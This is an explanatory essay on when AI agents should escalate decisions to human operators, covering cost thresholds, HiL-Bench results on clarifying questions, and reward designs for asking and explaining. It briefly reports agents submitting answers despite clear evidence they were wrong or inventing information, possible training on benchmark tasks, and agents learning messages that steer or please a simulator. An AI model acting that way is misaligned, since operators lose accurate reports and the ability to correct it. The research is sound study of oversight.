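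A company could instead estimate p from the agent's record on similar cases. This is difficult when experts judge only the cases the agent escalates, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points out. If an agent never escalates when it reports 90% confidence, nobody may discover that it is right only 60% of the time. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the AI's reliability and updates it as verdicts arrive. A company should expect a new agent to ask more questions at first, and should keep checking a sample of the cases it handles alone.

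### When the operator can be wrong too

The rule in *Act or Escalate?* assumes that the operator always decides correctly, which the experiments on permission prompts and on checking agents' work make hard to believe. The extension below is not in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's paper. It adds h, the chance that the operator decides correctly after reading the escalation:

expected cost of escalating = c + (1 − h) × C

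The agent should escalate when this is less than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to:

escalate when p < h − c/C

| Operator's chance of deciding correctly (h) | Threshold if a mistake costs 4 escalations | Threshold if a mistake costs 20 escalations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 65% | 85% |
| 70% | 45% | 65% |

In the refund example, an agent that is 70% likely to be right should ask an operator who is always right, because asking costs $10 and acting has an expected cost of $12. If the operator is right only 90% of the time, the added 10% chance of a $40 mistake raises the expected cost of asking to $14, so the agent should act. An unclear message or a tired operator lowers h, which makes escalation less valuable.

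The formula compares only two options, so it doesn't show that agents should act more freely when their operators are tired. An agent can often wait, take a smaller step that it can undo, or write a better message. The formula also shows how much a better message is worth. Raising h by five percentage points saves 5% of C on every escalation, which is $2 for the refund but $2,500 for a $50,000 mistake. An extra half-hour of reading is worthwhile for the $50,000 mistake but not for the refund.

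The calculation assumes that h doesn't depend on p, but the same case may be hard for both the agent and the operator. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) calls this problem "accuracy drag". Suppose a scanned invoice is so blurred that the agent has a 50% chance of reading it correctly and the operator 60%. Asking then improves the odds by only 10 points, less than the 25 points needed to justify asking when a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation. But an operator who spoke to the customer this morning may be almost certain of the answer in a case where the agent has no useful information. A company should therefore estimate h separately for each kind of case.

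The two chances can also be linked because the operator follows the agent. If an operator approves everything the agent proposes, h equals p, and asking adds a cost without preventing any mistakes. More generally, suppose that an operator approves every right action and catches a share d of the wrong ones. Then h = p + (1 − p) × d, and asking is worthwhile only when:

(1 − p) × d > c/C

The refusal rate in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment was 13.6%. If d equals that rate, a prompt about an action that is 90% likely to be right is worthwhile only if a mistake would do at least 74 times as much harm as the prompt. Mistakenly deleting a live database easily meets that condition, but mistakenly renaming a file doesn't.

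Both h and c can change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose accuracy first improves with practice and then declines with fatigue. It cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. Saketos and colleagues include the experts' queue in the decision. Either change is a reason to adjust the threshold with the operators' workload, provided the agent has a safe default for the serious cases it no longer sends them.

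### Noticing that something is missing

A threshold helps only once the agent knows it is making a doubtful decision. An agent asked to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database may choose a time limit and carry on without noticing that nobody had defined "quick".

That example comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a test by the AI data company Scale AI of whether coding agents notice such gaps. The researchers took 150 software tasks and 150 database queries from existing tests and removed some of the information, made it vague or contradicted it. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 planted gaps, usually three to five per task. A necessary value is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and two instructions conflict in 22%.

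Agents find most of the gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that can ask questions only at the start would therefore miss many of the important ones.

The agent can question a simulated human, which is another language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. The simulated human answers questions that target a gap and replies "irrelevant question" to any others. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, so guessing rarely works.

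The main measure of asking is *Ask-F1*. It combines precision, here the share of questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4 out of 50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, while the ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that asked five questions and found three of the gaps would score 60%.

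Ask-F1 treats all gaps as equally important. Failing to ask about the colour of a button counts as much as failing to ask which records to delete, because neither c nor C appears in the formula. HiL-Bench also has gaps in every task, so it can't measure how often an agent interrupts someone whose instructions were complete. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports this separately, with one rate for how often a model asks about clear requests and another for ambiguous ones.

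### How models scored in early and late 2026

The table shows results for the four models in the paper's main comparison, all from early 2026 or earlier. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
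| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Software tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

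The share of solved tasks falls so sharply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task. If the chances are independent, an agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four only 13% of the time, and an agent with a 90% chance will find all four 66% of the time.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 based its query on a database column that, according to its own documentation, did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more but didn't always act on it. In 8 of the 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked. Training a model to recognise its doubts may therefore not be enough to make it voice them.

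Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* was 79.7%, from the model Meta announced on 12 October in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and Grok 4.7 scored 76.0%. The margins of error were about four points, so any of these three could be the best. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%.

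The leaderboard's score is unlabelled, but its figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex match the shares of tasks they solved in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. But that difference is far too small to explain the improvement, and the paper's finding that leading models recover only a fraction of their full performance is out of date.

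How the newer models improved is less clear. The ranking doesn't report how many questions each model asked, so some may solve more tasks by asking many more questions. Developers may also have trained on the tasks, two-thirds of which are public, or on similar ones.

### Instructions and rewards for asking

Some of the early failures could be reduced just by changing the instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks in commercial coding products, some of which discourage questions once the agent has started to write code. OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks with its standard settings. When it was told that it must ask and would fail otherwise, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7.

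The best instructions for Claude Code raised its result only from 3% to 15%. A rule against inferring answers from the existing code affected it more than the demand to ask. Some wording that helped one product made another worse. A company should therefore test its instructions on its own agent and include tasks with no gaps, because a test where every task has gaps makes "you must ask" look better than it is.

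Training can teach a model when to ask and what to ask. In the HiL-Bench paper, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a fixed scoring rule instead of human ratings. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had found.

The agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions would score 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8, or −2.6 points. It would score 1.9 if it found the same four with five questions, and 0 if it never asked.

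In a task with four gaps, a successful question scores 0.3 plus 0.25 for the extra gap, and a failed one loses 0.1. With these numbers, the model gains on average from asking any question with more than about a 15% chance of success (0.1 / 0.65). That threshold may suit an operator who is already chatting with the agent, but it is probably too low for a busy specialist. A penalty of 0.55 would raise it to 50%.

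The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks of one type, either software or database queries, and tested it on 30 new ones, then did the same for the other type. Precision and recall both improved. The model also solved more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on solving them. Training on each type improved its questions about the other, though by less than training on the same type. The paper plots these gains but doesn't state their size.

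Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. It may have learned something simpler, such as that tasks in this format always have several gaps and that the simulated human will fill them. Both types of task share these features, so the transfer between them fits either explanation. Testing the trained model on tasks with no missing information would help distinguish the two, because a model that can detect such uncertainty should ask almost no questions there.

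Other work tries to make each question more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model that solved 36.8% of a set of software tasks with an average of 3.0 questions, about as many as GPT-5 solved with 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. When prompted directly, GPT-5.5 asked good questions but too few, with 59% precision and 15% recall. *CONTRA* raised its recall to 37% but lowered its precision to 50%. An office agent could apply the same test by considering what it would do after each possible reply, and asking only if different replies would lead to different actions.

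### What a simulated human leaves out

None of this training teaches an agent to write a clear and complete message. In *Act or Escalate?*, the agent escalates by outputting only the digit 1. In HiL-Bench, it asks a question, but the simulated human already has a list of the missing information. "Which fallback value should the parser use?" could get the exact answer from the simulated human, whereas an operator who hasn't been following the task might reply "Which parser?" HiL-Bench rejects very broad questions, so the training rewards some precision, but it gives no credit for explaining the consequences, offering options or stating a default action.

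Simulated users are also more forthcoming than real people. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a person knew facts missing from the agent's request and records, and recorded 79 sessions with 19 people. After the agent proposed an incorrect plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

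Commenting on a plan is different from answering a direct question, so we can't infer from the 43% how often people would fail to answer the questions in HiL-Bench. But an agent that has practised only with a very helpful simulated person may treat an incomplete reply as complete. It needs to learn to check whether a reply fully answers its question and, if not, to ask a narrower one. Zhou used the recorded sessions to build a simulated operator that behaves more like the participants, which should make such training more realistic.

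The four frontier models in Zhou's study still had difficulty choosing what to ask about. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that wouldn't.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reward an assistant for increasing a person's ability to bring about the changes they want, which should encourage it to leave important decisions to the person. A simulated programmer solved 192% more coding problems on average with this assistant than with a conventionally trained one.

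### Rewarding the operator's later decision

A more direct approach is to reward a message when it leads a real person to the right decision. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for people judging whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The AI's explanation gave no verdict, only two to six hints about what to look for. Their method has three main steps:

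1. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, each of whom saw a text with one of two explanations.
2. They trained a small *decision simulator* to predict, from the text and the explanation, how likely people were to answer "human" or "AI".
3. They trained a language model to write new explanations, with a reward based on the simulator's estimate that a person would then answer correctly.

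The reward was the logarithm of that estimate, minus a small penalty for length. The logarithm gives more weight to explanations that mislead most people. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, but raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to different kinds of explanation. Participants who saw no explanation were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 63.8% for those who saw explanations from the new method and 55.2% for the best alternative. A model trained on 18,891 human preferences between explanations did no better than the other alternatives, so the explanations people liked did little to help them decide. In a second task, identifying an American politician's party from a speech, accuracy was 50.7% with no explanation and 61.7% with the new method.

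Training on the volunteers' real decisions made a large difference. The best alternative followed the same steps but replaced the volunteers with a language model. With the original explanations, the model answered correctly 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for real people. It probably recognised AI-written text without needing the explanation, so its answers were a poor guide to what would help a person.

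Applying this to escalations calls for caution. People were still wrong more than a third of the time, and the simulator picked the more helpful of two explanations for the same text only 64% of the time.

More seriously, the method may work by steering people. After training, 81% of the explanations for AI-written texts pointed to features that suggest AI, compared with less than 40% for the alternatives. If people mostly follow these hints, their accuracy depends on how well the model recognises AI text. That is useful when the model is better at the task than they are. But an agent escalates because it is unsure, and an operator who just follows its hints brings h back down to p. The agent's message therefore has to help the operator use knowledge that the agent lacks.

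Shu and colleagues didn't train their model to decide when to ask, but their method would fit the cost rule. An agent could receive the following rewards in training, on cases where the right decision is known:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Acts correctly | 0 |
| Acts wrongly | −C |
| Escalates | −c − C × (1 − h) |

Here h is the predicted chance that an operator who reads this particular message will decide correctly, and c includes the time they need to read it. A single reward would then train both when the agent asks and what it writes, because the agent could score higher by acting alone when it is reliable, asking when it isn't, and writing short messages that lead to the right decision.

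A company that tried this would need regular decisions from real operators to keep the simulator accurate. Otherwise the agent could learn to write messages that score well with the simulator but confuse people, much as models trained on approval can learn to persuade. The company would have to determine the right decision by checking what happened, not by whether the operator approved. Training should also include many cases where the agent's recommendation is wrong, so that in those cases the agent earns the most reward for a message that leads the operator to overrule it.
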